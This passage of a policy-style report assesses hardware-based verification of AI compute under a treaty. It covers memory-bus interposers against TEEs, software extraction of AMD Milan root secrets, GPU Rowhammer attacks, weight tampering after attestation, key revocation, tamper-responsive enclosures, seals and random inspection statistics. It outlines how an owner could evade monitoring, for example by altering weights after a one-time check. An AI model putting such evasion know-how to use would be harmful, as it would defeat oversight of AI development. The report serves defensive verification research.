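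*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists as a goal that interposers on memory and on the connection to the GPU should be unable to leak data or code. The paper also calls it "unacceptable" for the same message to produce the same ciphertext twice on that connection, and Nvidia's encryption there changes with every message. For data in the server's memory, however, Nvidia relied on the processor's manufacturer, and the manufacturers used deterministic encryption. The paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but a $1,000 device on the memory bus is hard to put in that category, particularly when the stated goal covers such devices.

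### The vendors' reply

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are outside what its TEEs are meant to prevent. AMD ruled out a fix for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) also declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for the two DDR4 attacks. Verifiers depend on manufacturers' notices and status labels to decide which machines to trust, so if a manufacturer does not count an attack as a flaw, the affected machines may keep their good rating.

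The vendors' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, whose provider has a reputation to lose. Memory encryption still helps this customer, for example by stopping a thief from reading a stolen memory module. But the customer has to trust more people than the provider's management. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for an attack.

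Schneier objected that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to protect against physical access. As a criticism of the cloud business, this is slightly overstated, because Intel had published the limits of its design. But the objection is right about monitoring, where the owner of the servers is the suspect. A verifier who assumes that the owner will not tamper with the memory has already assumed much of what attestation was supposed to prove.

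Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in services that were already running. BuilderNet, which assembles transaction blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month, uses TDX so that users don't have to trust its server operators. The team showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation report to find out how well the owner physically protects the machine. To follow this advice, a treaty verifier would have to send inspectors or rely on someone else who has been inside the facility.

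### Stronger memory encryption

The direct remedy is to bring back both encryption that never repeats and checks against altered and replayed data. This requires new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change memory encryption on existing processors through microcode, the internal code that manufacturers can update after sale.

Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and recommends it as additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. An integrity check can detect altered data, but it does not prevent an observer from recognising repeated values, which is the weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited.

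Research designs suggest that full protection need not slow servers much. The design in *Secure Scattered Memory* prevents replay and ran about 10% slower than AES-XTS in its designers' experiments. Because GPUs do most of the computation in AI, a 10% loss on the server processor might slow a training run by much less. The time needed to deploy improved processors is a bigger obstacle. If they took four years to spread, the figure Ansari cites for on-chip meters, verifiers would face vulnerable servers into the 2030s.

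### Approved processors and trusted sites

Until then, verifiers can try to confirm that a processor is in a place where nobody would attach an interposer. Each Intel server has an identifier that appears in the certificate for its signing key. According to Flashbots, a company that develops software for Ethereum, Google Cloud now runs a public registry where anyone can check whether an identifier belongs to one of Google's machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of verified cloud hardware for the same purpose. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can still sign reports with it, but a verifier using such a list would reject them.

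Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. A newly installed server generates an identity, the cloud provider signs a statement that this identity is part of its inventory, and the server includes the identity in every attestation report. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed server out of the building. The server would continue to pass attestation until the endorsement expired or the provider corrected its records.

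*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more demanding scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a server has started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. The processor's report and the TPM's report cover some of the same software, so the verifier can compare them and notice if someone has combined reports from two machines. The team built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved mathematically that the scheme resists relay attacks by software.

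The proof rests on two assumptions that a monitoring scheme cannot take for granted. The first is that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail made such forgery possible, so a verifier would also have to check the processor against an approved list. The second is that the data centre's owner does not tamper with the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues describe the data centre as a disinterested third party, which may be accurate when a regulator is checking a developer that rents its servers from an unrelated company. But Google develops frontier models in its own data centres, so if a regulator were checking its training runs, Google would be vouching for itself through the registry.

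Inspectors could compile the list instead. They would visit the site, record each processor and seal the servers before anyone used them. Attestation would then show that a report came from a registered machine, and the seals would have to show that nobody had moved or opened the machine. This could work, but most of the security would come from the inspectors.

### Whether newer GPUs identify their host

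By late 2026 the industry was still working on the gap between the processor's report and the GPU's. Asad and Grunseid describe a procedure for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in which a verifier checks a TDX report together with a separate report from Nvidia's hardware. Blackwell can also directly encrypt its connection to a compatible processor, which protects against someone who taps the connection. But an owner with a stolen Intel key could forge the processor's evidence, including any claim that the connection is encrypted.

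Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are drafting a common format for joint reports in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) want customers to release secrets only when all the components in a report are provably bound to each other. Their July 2026 draft has a field for recording whether the components are bound ("true", "false" or "unknown"), but the field is optional. The format also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct connections such as Nvidia's NVLink. Large training runs depend on those connections, so the draft does not yet fit the workloads that would matter most for an AI treaty.

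Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks use the company's own server processors, so the results on Intel and AMD chips may not apply to them. But in June 2026, Nertney and Gilson still listed binding the components of such a rack together among the open problems. Before relying on the new processors, a verifier would also want independent tests of their memory encryption.

Even a reliable binding would help less against an owner than against an outsider. If every GPU signed its host server's identity along with its own report, a report taken from another computer would contain the wrong host's identity. The attacker would then need the signing key of the server that the GPU was really in. This would stop someone who had broken into a single machine, but not an owner who runs the data centre and can put an interposer in every host to extract its key.

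## Testing firmware, software and the replacement of broken keys

Someone has to fit an interposer by hand on each server, but a flaw in firmware can let the owner forge reports by running a script on every machine in the fleet.

Reusing one flaw across many chips makes cheating much cheaper at scale. If the owner spends $10 million to find a flaw and almost nothing to exploit it on each chip, unlocking 10,000 chips costs about $1,000 each, and unlocking 100,000 costs about $100 each. The attack also breaks no seal and needs few accomplices.

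The manufacturer can often fix software flaws with an update, also at little cost per chip, which helps the verifier. Ordinary security relies on owners wanting such updates, but an owner who is deceiving a verifier would rather keep the flawed version or go back to it.

### Secure boot and rollback protection

Secure boot controls which software may run at start-up by having each piece check the manufacturer's signature on the next before running it. The first piece is the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer builds into the chip and that nobody can change afterwards. Attestation is a separate process that reports which software ran.

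Old firmware is a problem for both secure boot and attestation. The manufacturer's signature on an old version stays valid after somebody finds a serious bug in it, so an owner could reinstall that version, pass secure boot and exploit the bug. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. In one form, the chip refuses to run any version below a minimum, which it typically records in fuses that cannot be restored once blown. In another, old versions can still run, but each version gets a different attestation key, so old firmware cannot be passed off as new.

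AMD chose separate keys for SEV-SNP, its current TEE for servers. Under the earlier SEV, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains, a chip had the same key whatever firmware it ran. An attacker could install an old version, steal the key and sign reports that claimed the newest one. SEV-SNP instead calculates a seed for each version from a root secret in the chip's fuses, using a hash function H:

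seed for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root secret

A chip running version 10 receives the result of 245 rounds of hashing. It can hash further to calculate the seeds for versions 9 and below, but it cannot work backwards to version 11. Breaking version 10 therefore doesn't help an attacker satisfy a verifier who insists on version 11. AMD repeats the calculation for three layers of updatable code and derives the attestation key from the final result. Anyone with the root secret can calculate the key for every version.

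### The root secret of AMD's Milan processors

In 2026, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences extracted that secret from AMD's Milan processor using only software, by combining two flaws. Milan is the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors and the first to support SEV-SNP.

The first flaw was in Milan's boot ROM, which checked the signature on encrypted firmware but did not check the decrypted result. AMD had acknowledged this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details, and nobody had publicly shown how to exploit it. The researchers used it to run their own code on the security processor that produces attestation reports. On its own, this gave them keys only for the lowest firmware version, because the hash chain worked as intended.

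The second flaw was that AMD had prevented later software from reading the secret in the fuses but not from writing to those fuses. The researchers found two ways to recover the secret by writing to them.

An owner who has the root secret can sign a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. A verifier who accepts only the latest firmware would receive a report that names that version, with a valid signature from a real AMD chip. Updating the machine does not help, because the new keys come from the same secret. Even an honest owner could have a compromised chip if a previous owner copied the secret before selling the chip.

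The attack needs no special equipment, but the attacker must be able to administer the server and rewrite its stored firmware, which many servers allow through a remote management controller. Each chip has its own secret, so the owner would have to repeat the attack on every server, but could probably automate much of the work. An earlier attack obtained the same secret by disturbing the processor's voltage, which typically meant opening the machine. Both new methods permanently alter some fuses, which an inspector with the right tools might be able to detect, but a remote verifier would see only the valid signature.

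The experiments covered only Milan. Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same flawed boot ROM but do not use the versioned keys. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step. The experiments did not test whether the fuses in these two generations are better protected, which would matter if someone found another way to run code on their security processors.

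AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. The attack does depend on that flaw, but AMD's protection against it was the set of versioned keys, which the fuse attack defeats. Milan's boot ROM cannot be changed and will still load the old, vulnerable firmware. The researchers recommend using hardware to block writes to the secret fuses, and making mandatory an error check that AMD designed for those fuses but left switched off. These remedies are mainly for future chips.

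### Memory errors in GPUs

Software can also attack a GPU by disturbing its memory. In Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such errors to corrupt the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory a program may use. An ordinary program could then read and change all of the GPU's memory, and the team then took control of the host computer.

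The test used an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, with error correction switched off. Finding each usable error took about three hours. The program then gained control of the GPU's memory in less than 20 seconds. In 1,000 trials against a cryptographic library from Nvidia, the team recovered the private key 44 times, although each key was in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. If the trials are independent, an attacker who watched 50 key exchanges would have about a 90% chance of capturing at least one key. The recovered keys were short-lived ones belonging to another program, and the GPU's own attestation key stayed secret.

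Nvidia recommended error correction as a defence, but researchers soon got past it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced over 7,000 times as many errors as the first attack of this kind had on the same model of GPU, the A6000. Its error correction can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it can treat three as one and change the wrong bit. With error correction on, the team needed four days to find suitable errors and less than two minutes to use them to take control.

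These results do not yet carry over to the GPUs that do most large-scale AI training. The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, whereas Nvidia's A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and *GPUThor* found no errors on the HBM cards it tested. According to the paper, the A100 uses error correction of the same strength, so a triple error could get past it, but nobody has shown how to cause one there. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* goes further than the paper, relaying a report that the attack can still work on the A100. Attacks on GDDR6 improved quickly, so a verifier should not assume that HBM will stay safe.

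An owner would also gain little by attacking an ordinary GPU that it already controls. The attack would matter for monitoring if it worked in Nvidia's confidential mode, which is supposed to exclude the owner, but *GPUBreach* lists that case as "unknown". Memory errors might have a simpler use for an owner, as an excuse to take a monitored chip out of service. After 18 hours of attack, the A6000 flagged itself as defective and eligible for replacement, and an owner might be able to trigger the same flag on a monitored chip.

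Stronger error correction would help, but the existing kind already takes up 6.25% of GDDR6 memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. Both papers also recommend memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Like the fuse protection, this requires new hardware.

### Changing a model after it has passed the check

An owner may be able to mislead a verifier about a model without any keys. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium worked with Nvidia to show how someone who had compromised the computers running a model could change its answers. In one case, the team remotely altered the model's weights and raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said such an attack took less than a minute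 and users would not notice it.

Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that traditional security tools can miss the change. This is plausible, since those tools mostly watch files, programs and network traffic, while the change is in the model's working memory. But Eclypsium sells tools for checking firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that ordinary tools are inadequate. Nvidia had an interest in the opposite conclusion. Its spokesperson said that strong memory protections would block this kind of attack, and the company announced its own new security platform.

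The two altered models are the strongest evidence, and two outside hardware experts endorsed the findings. Other parts are warnings about what could happen. Eclypsium's technical report, quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), suggests that a subtle change could make a model write insecure code. Eclypsium also says the problem extends beyond Nvidia, although it used Nvidia's platform for the demonstration. A verifier cannot learn from this evidence how hard it is to compromise a well-defended data centre in the first place.

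That last question matters less for a monitoring scheme, because the owner already administers the computers. NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a developer could load an approved model, pass the check, and then change the weights. Confidential mode should prevent this, but TEE.fail showed that an owner may be able to defeat it.

A verifier could ask for new measurements at unpredictable times while the model is running. These would have to cover the program code as well as the weights. In another *GPUBreach* experiment, the attackers changed a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library without changing the weights. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The software that takes the measurements must also be outside the owner's control.

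### Patching, revoking, reissuing and replacing

After a break, the manufacturer would normally start by issuing a patch. The verifier then raises the minimum firmware version it accepts and sets a deadline for updating, because otherwise a dishonest owner could keep the flawed version indefinitely. A short deadline leaves less time for cheating, but it also gives honest owners less time to test the update before installing it on thousands of machines.

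A patch does not protect keys that an attacker has already copied, so the verifier also has to revoke any exposed keys and the manufacturer has to issue new ones. AMD's hash chain was meant to combine these steps, because raising the version number gives every updated chip a new key that old firmware cannot calculate. This works only as long as the root secret is safe.

Once someone has copied a chip's root secret, replacing its keys remotely is no longer secure. The chip normally proves its identity with its old key before it receives a new one, and the thief can do the same. AMD also lets cloud companies install their own attestation keys, but the original key protects the delivery of the new one, so anyone with the root secret could undermine both. An inspector could supervise the installation of a new secret in person if the chip had somewhere to store it and its start-up code were still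 trustworthy. Milan's start-up code does not meet the second condition.

| What has broken | Can a patch repair it? | Can the chip get a trustworthy new key remotely? | Main option left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updatable firmware, with the root secret still safe | Yes | Yes | Require the new version |
| One chip's root secret | No | No | Revoke or replace that chip |
| Boot ROM or fuse protection in a whole generation | Usually no | Not if the flaw exposes root secrets | Revoke the generation, or add inspections |
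| The algorithm that protects firmware signatures | Only if the boot ROM supports another | Only after secure boot is sound again | Switch algorithms or replace the chips |

Revoking one chip is easy, but the verifier has to know which chip to revoke. Copying a chip's secret does not alert the verifier. The verifier might catch an owner who uses the same identity on two machines at once, but not one who uses it carefully on a single machine. If a flaw affects a whole generation of chips, the verifier may therefore have no good reason to distrust one chip more than another.

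The verifier may be unwilling to revoke the entire generation because of the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that it contains 500,000 GPUs worth $30,000 each. Declaring all of them untrusted would put $15 billion of equipment out of lawful use, most of it probably belonging to owners who had done nothing wrong. If the flaw were in the server processors, replacing those would cost much less, but the GPUs might stand idle in the meantime. In a treaty, both sides could own the same kind of chip, so a state that demanded revocation would also be shutting down its own. An owner who expects the verifier not to revoke the chips has little reason to fear the threat.

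Partial measures are more credible. The verifier could keep accepting reports from the affected generation of chips but treat them as weak evidence and inspect the sites that use them more often. It could also bar the chips from the most sensitive work and set a date for retiring them. Such arrangements are easier to agree on before a break, when neither side knows whose chips will be affected. A scheme could also require owners to keep spare hardware or pay into a replacement fund, so that a later revocation would do them less harm.

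### Cheaper discovery of flaws

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that finding a flaw costs $10 million. AI may make that estimate far too high. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, although experts had already examined the scheme for two years.

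HAWK was a mathematical design that nobody had yet deployed, so the result does not give the cost of breaking a particular chip's firmware. Firmware is often secret, and testing an attack may require hardware. Still, the figure shows how much the fixed cost could fall. If the fixed cost were $100,000 instead of $10 million, the attack in the earlier example, at $1,000 per chip, would break even at four chips rather than 345.

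Easier firmware analysis would also make it harder to protect customers by withholding details of flaws. AMD's 2021 bulletin gave few details of the Milan boot flaw, and more than four years passed before the researchers sent AMD a working attack. They developed it by studying historical bulletins and reverse-engineering the firmware, and AI systems could speed up this kind of work. A verifier should assume that even a brief notice about a flaw may soon lead to a usable attack.

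Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws first. For updatable firmware, this might favour the defence if verifiers insist on prompt updates. A boot ROM flaw that AI finds before manufacture costs little to correct, but the same flaw found three years later may be permanent. The search should therefore be most thorough before the design goes to the factory, and should cover the fuses and other circuits as well as the code.

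### Signatures that must outlast the chip

A monitoring scheme could also fail without any mistake in the firmware if someone broke its signature algorithms. Milan uses RSA signatures to check firmware and elliptic-curve signatures for attestation, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both.

The firmware signature matters more than the signature on a report. Someone who could forge it could make every chip that trusts the same manufacturer's key accept malicious firmware, so secure boot has to remain sound for as long as the chips are in use. A report's signature only has to be secure until the verifier has received the report and stored it safely, because a later forger cannot change that record. But if the owner keeps the logs and hands them over only when an auditor asks, a future forger could fabricate them.

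Some post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers, also face new attacks. In November 2026, Anthropic published an internal model's results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the US signature standard ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the new attack did not break the standard, but it expected the attack to improve. In December, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in its standards. These assessments are a good reason to keep moving to post-quantum signatures, but a weaker basis for permanently building a single lattice algorithm into a boot ROM that may have to work until the late 2030s.

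Chip designers can reduce the risk by using signatures that depend only on hash functions, which attacks on lattices would not affect. These signatures are larger than the ones in common use, but a chip checks its firmware rarely enough that the extra size is tolerable. Another option is to require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both.

A chip could also let its owner or manufacturer replace the algorithm and public key after sale. This would avoid scrapping the hardware when an algorithm fails, but attackers could target the replacement mechanism. One of the two attacks on Milan's fuses used an undocumented function to replace AMD's public key with the attacker's own.

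## Protecting the device with enclosures, seals and inspections

An owner needs physical access to the hardware to fit an interposer or probe a chip for its keys. An enclosure can make this access harder, leave evidence of it, or erase the keys before the owner reaches them. It does not stop attacks on firmware, which an owner can carry out without opening the case.

### What each type of protection can promise

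O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers, but not all. An example is a hard material around a circuit board, which an attacker must remove without breaking the parts underneath. A tamper-evident seal may take seconds to cut, but an inspector can see that someone has cut it. A tamper-responsive case reacts to tampering without needing an inspection.

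Tamper evidence can be enough for checking past use. Suppose a regulator receives signed usage reports from a data centre all year and inspects it every December. If the seals are intact and hard to counterfeit, the regulator can accept the year's reports. If a device has a broken seal, the regulator can reject everything it signed since the last inspection. By then, the owner may have deceived the regulator for up to a year.

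Petrie and Aarne want a tamper-responsive enclosure for promises about the future, because a state that leaves a treaty could otherwise cut its seals openly and use the chips as it likes. Protecting secrets also requires an immediate response to tampering, because discovering months later that a thief copied a model's weights does not get them back.

### Detecting an intrusion

One way to detect an intrusion is to run a fine conductive mesh through the walls of the case. A circuit inside the case keeps measuring the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A drill that cuts a wire changes the resistance, and a probe near the wires can change the capacitance.

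Radio sensing monitors the space inside the case. A transmitter sends out radio waves, and a receiver records the pattern of their reflections from the surfaces inside. A needle pushed through an air vent changes the pattern. This could suit AI servers, whose cases need openings for air or coolant that would leave gaps in a mesh. But Petrie and Aarne note that detection tests on one prototype used only metal probes. A plastic or glass tool might be harder to detect.

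Some attacks, such as disturbing the chip's voltage or cooling it far below its normal temperature, do not require entering the case. Other sensors can check for these. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) describes programmable chips that monitor their own clock, voltage and temperature and can trigger a response. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making several such defences check and trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot study and defeat them one at a time.

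All these sensors need power when the machine is unplugged, or an attacker could disable them by unplugging it before opening it. A battery can keep them running, including during shipment, but the designer has to decide what happens when it runs flat. If the chip treats a flat battery as tampering, GPUs left too long in storage could become permanently unusable, but if it doesn't, an attacker can wait for the battery to run out and then open the machine without triggering the sensors.

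### Keys that depend on the case

A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery because it calculates a key from tiny manufacturing differences between objects. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, so a chip can measure its own mesh at start-up and derive a key that no other device has. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements change and the chip gets the wrong key. The key doesn't exist while the power is off, so an attacker who opens an unplugged device finds no key to copy. Once the chip is running, the circuit that measured the mesh can monitor it and erase the key if anything changes.

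Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so a running chip needs both. They also warn that an attacker might read the key as it travels along the chip's wires. The best defence is to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the mesh.

A PUF is also better at protecting secrets than at enforcing limits. To stop a tampered chip from working, the key must unlock something the chip needs, such as its firmware. But many chips run the same firmware, so an owner who obtained one unlocked copy, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could use it on all of them.

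### Erasing keys and disabling chips

Erasing a chip's keys stops it from signing reports or decrypting protected data, but its arithmetic circuits may still work. Erasure is enough to protect a secret, but a state that has left a treaty and no longer needs to sign anything could keep using the chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable the chip itself:

- A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through critical parts. This requires no change to the main chip, so engineers could add it to existing hardware.
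- Antifuses are tiny switches that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through a new chip and make it work only while they stay open.
- Nanothermite, a reactive material that burns very hot, could coat the chip's surface and ignite on a small electrical pulse. This is the most experimental option.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, since a remote trigger could be used for sabotage.

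The verifier also has to learn that a device has erased its keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any device that misses one. But ordinary breakdowns also stop the signal, and they happen every day in a large data centre.

### Protection inside the chip

An attacker who gets through an enclosure's single boundary may reach everything inside. In 2025, Petrie proposed an off-switch that instead spreads the defence over thousands of independent security blocks within the chip.

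Each block has an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance. Every operation uses one unit, and when none are left the block stops the logic it controls, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data. An old licence cannot be reused because the next random number is different.

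An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks one by one. One tool for this is a focused ion beam, which can cut and reconnect wires on a finished chip. Petrie notes that the most common type of focused ion beam is too coarse for the features on leading AI chips.

Having many blocks offers less protection against a flaw they all share, such as a faulty signature check, because one trick could defeat them all. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. Auditors would also have to confirm that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks. Ansari points out that the blocks are also exposed across the chip, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. An enclosure would address this, and Petrie lists enclosures among the possible extra defences.

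Petrie's off-switch is only a design, but AMD is bringing chips with another built-in physical defence to market. Its Versal TR chips, announced in November 2026, protect the back of the silicon. Many modern chips sit face down on the circuit board, so removing the cooler and packaging exposes the back. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker with the right microscope and laser can then observe the transistors through it. In an earlier bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, AMD said that such an attack on its older 7-Series chips was outside their threat model, and advised customers at high risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

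AMD's Versal TR chip has a second piece of silicon, containing sensors, bonded over the entire back of the main one. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which carries AMD's press release, the chip will not start if someone tampers with this layer or removes it. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028. The press release gives no results from attempted attacks.

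The intended customers for AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips include defence, critical infrastructure and financial technology (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). The fastest version performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of the H100's figure. Protecting a large GPU the same way could be difficult because its heat leaves through the back of the chip, where the protective layer would sit.

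A lighter approach is for the chip to detect whether someone has opened its package. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) programmed a commercial AMD chip to measure electrical impedance, which changes when someone removes material to expose the back of the chip. The method detected this tampering at different temperatures. However, the chip used 16-nanometre technology, several generations behind current AI chips, so the result does not show that the method would work on a GPU whose power use changes rapidly.

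### The record of certified devices and seals

The best evidence on enclosures comes from small devices that banks and governments use to store cryptographic keys. The US standard for these devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that under the current version, FIPS 140-3, a Level 4 device should stay secure when someone pushes it outside its normal operating range, and should have defences against deliberately induced faults.

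Very few products reach Level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. IBM's 4770, a plug-in card with a tamper-responsive boundary, received its certificate in 2023 under the previous version of the standard. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists an expiry date of 21 September 2026, which does not mean that anyone has broken the card. The German company Utimaco announced another device in October 2025 and says in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* that it designed the device to meet Level 4 of the new version.

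A Level 4 certificate shows that a device met a fixed list of requirements, but not how much it would cost to defeat the device. A verifier would need that figure to judge whether a state could afford to open thousands of them. The certificate for IBM's 4770 has "N/A" under "Mitigation of Other Attacks", a category for attacks that the standard did not test. According to a copy on the certification database sec-certs, the card's security policy restricts the validation to fixed configurations and does not allow firmware updates. A guarantee processor whose rules change with a treaty would need a different arrangement, or a new validation after each update.

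The lack of publicly known breaks is only weak evidence that states can't open these devices, since an intelligence agency that could do so would probably keep quiet. The makers also publish little about their defences, which makes independent testing harder. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

An enclosure is only part of the defence. Researchers extracted keys from an older IBM device, the 4758, through the software running on the card, without opening the case. According to a copy of certification data from Cryptsoft, a 1999 certificate for one model of the 4758 gives an overall rating of Level 3 but names only the two lowest layers of its start-up software. A verifier therefore has to check both the certificate's level and which software it covers.

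Seals have a weaker record. Petrie and Aarne cite research on tamper-indicating devices that found attackers could apparently defeat Cold War seals. They argue that an owner would struggle to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. This is persuasive if the owner is a company with a few trusted employees, but less so if it is a state. If opening and restoring a seal took one hour, 200 specialists could treat 10,000 devices in 50 working hours. Cameras that the owner cannot control would make such an operation much harder to hide, and using several kinds of seal would slow it down.

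### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Existing enclosures protect small, cool devices that rarely need maintenance. Nvidia's B200 GPU can produce 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and an enclosure for it has to release that heat without giving an attacker a way to reach the device.

If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metallic foam that blocks any straight path into the case, and using radio sensing to check that nobody has altered the foam. A liquid-cooled system could keep a closed loop of coolant inside the case and transfer its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe has to pass through the case.

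AI hardware also fails often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, a model released in 2024, used 16,000 H100 GPUs and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. At the run's overall rate, an enclosure holding one GPU would have an interruption about every five years, while a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have one about every 26 days. Not every interruption requires opening the hardware, so these figures probably overstate the number of repairs. Newer GPUs may also fail at a different rate.

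Large enclosures are easier to design because they need not fit closely around each chip, but they have to be opened more often and expose more GPUs if an attacker gets in. Including spare GPUs allows the case to stay shut until several have failed. Alternatively, the owner can replace the whole sealed unit and store the faulty one for an inspector. If technicians have to open cases, the verifier needs to supervise them or examine the work afterwards, because an owner could disguise tampering as a repair.

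False alarms become expensive in large data centres. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 enclosures, each containing one $30,000 GPU, and each enclosure gives a false alarm once a century on average. There would be 1,000 false alarms a year. If each one destroys the GPU, the owner loses $30 million a year, or 1% of the hardware's original value. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners might tolerate a total cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations require it. Over four years, false alarms alone would add 4%.

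Erasing keys would waste less hardware than destroying GPUs, but someone would have to inspect each device and install new keys. Less sensitive sensors would reduce the number of alarms but make it easier for a careful attacker to avoid triggering one.

### How many devices to inspect

Inspectors do not need to examine every device if they choose at random. Suppose an owner has altered a share f of its devices, and an inspector who examines an altered device notices the alteration with probability d. If the inspectors examine n devices, their chance of finding at least one alteration is about

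1 − (1 − f × d)^n

For example, if the owner has altered 1% of the devices and inspectors always recognise an alteration, 300 inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors recognise only half of the alterations, the chance falls to 78%. The table shows the chance for other values, also with 300 inspections.

| Share of devices altered | Inspectors notice every alteration | They notice half | They notice one in ten |
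|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The size of the fleet hardly matters if the fleet is much larger than the sample. If an owner has altered 1% of the devices, the same 300 inspections work about as well for a fleet of 10,000 as for a million. This makes random inspection a practical way to enforce a limit on large training runs, because an owner would have to alter many chips to evade the limit.

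Inspections offer almost no protection for a secret that an attacker can steal from a single device. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered device among 100,000, inspectors would have to examine 95,000, even if they never missed an alteration. By then, the attacker might already have the secret. A tamper-responsive enclosure is much more useful in this case.

The formula also assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to notice something, which is not true if the owner uses one method that the inspectors may not know about. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can recognise the method, in which case they always notice it. The chance of detection is then about 48% instead of 78%, and no number of inspections can raise it above 50%. Adding a different kind of test would be more useful than repeating the same one on more devices.

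The sample must also be random. Inspectors need a complete list of devices and quick access to those they choose, so that the owner cannot replace altered devices before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors should also treat a missing device as a possible violation.

### Adding protection to old chips or building it into new ones

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip gives the strongest protection. Signals that never leave the chip are difficult to intercept or falsify, and nobody can divert the chip before the guarantee processor is added. But this approach requires the chip manufacturer's cooperation, may make the design harder for outsiders to audit, and doesn't protect chips already in use.

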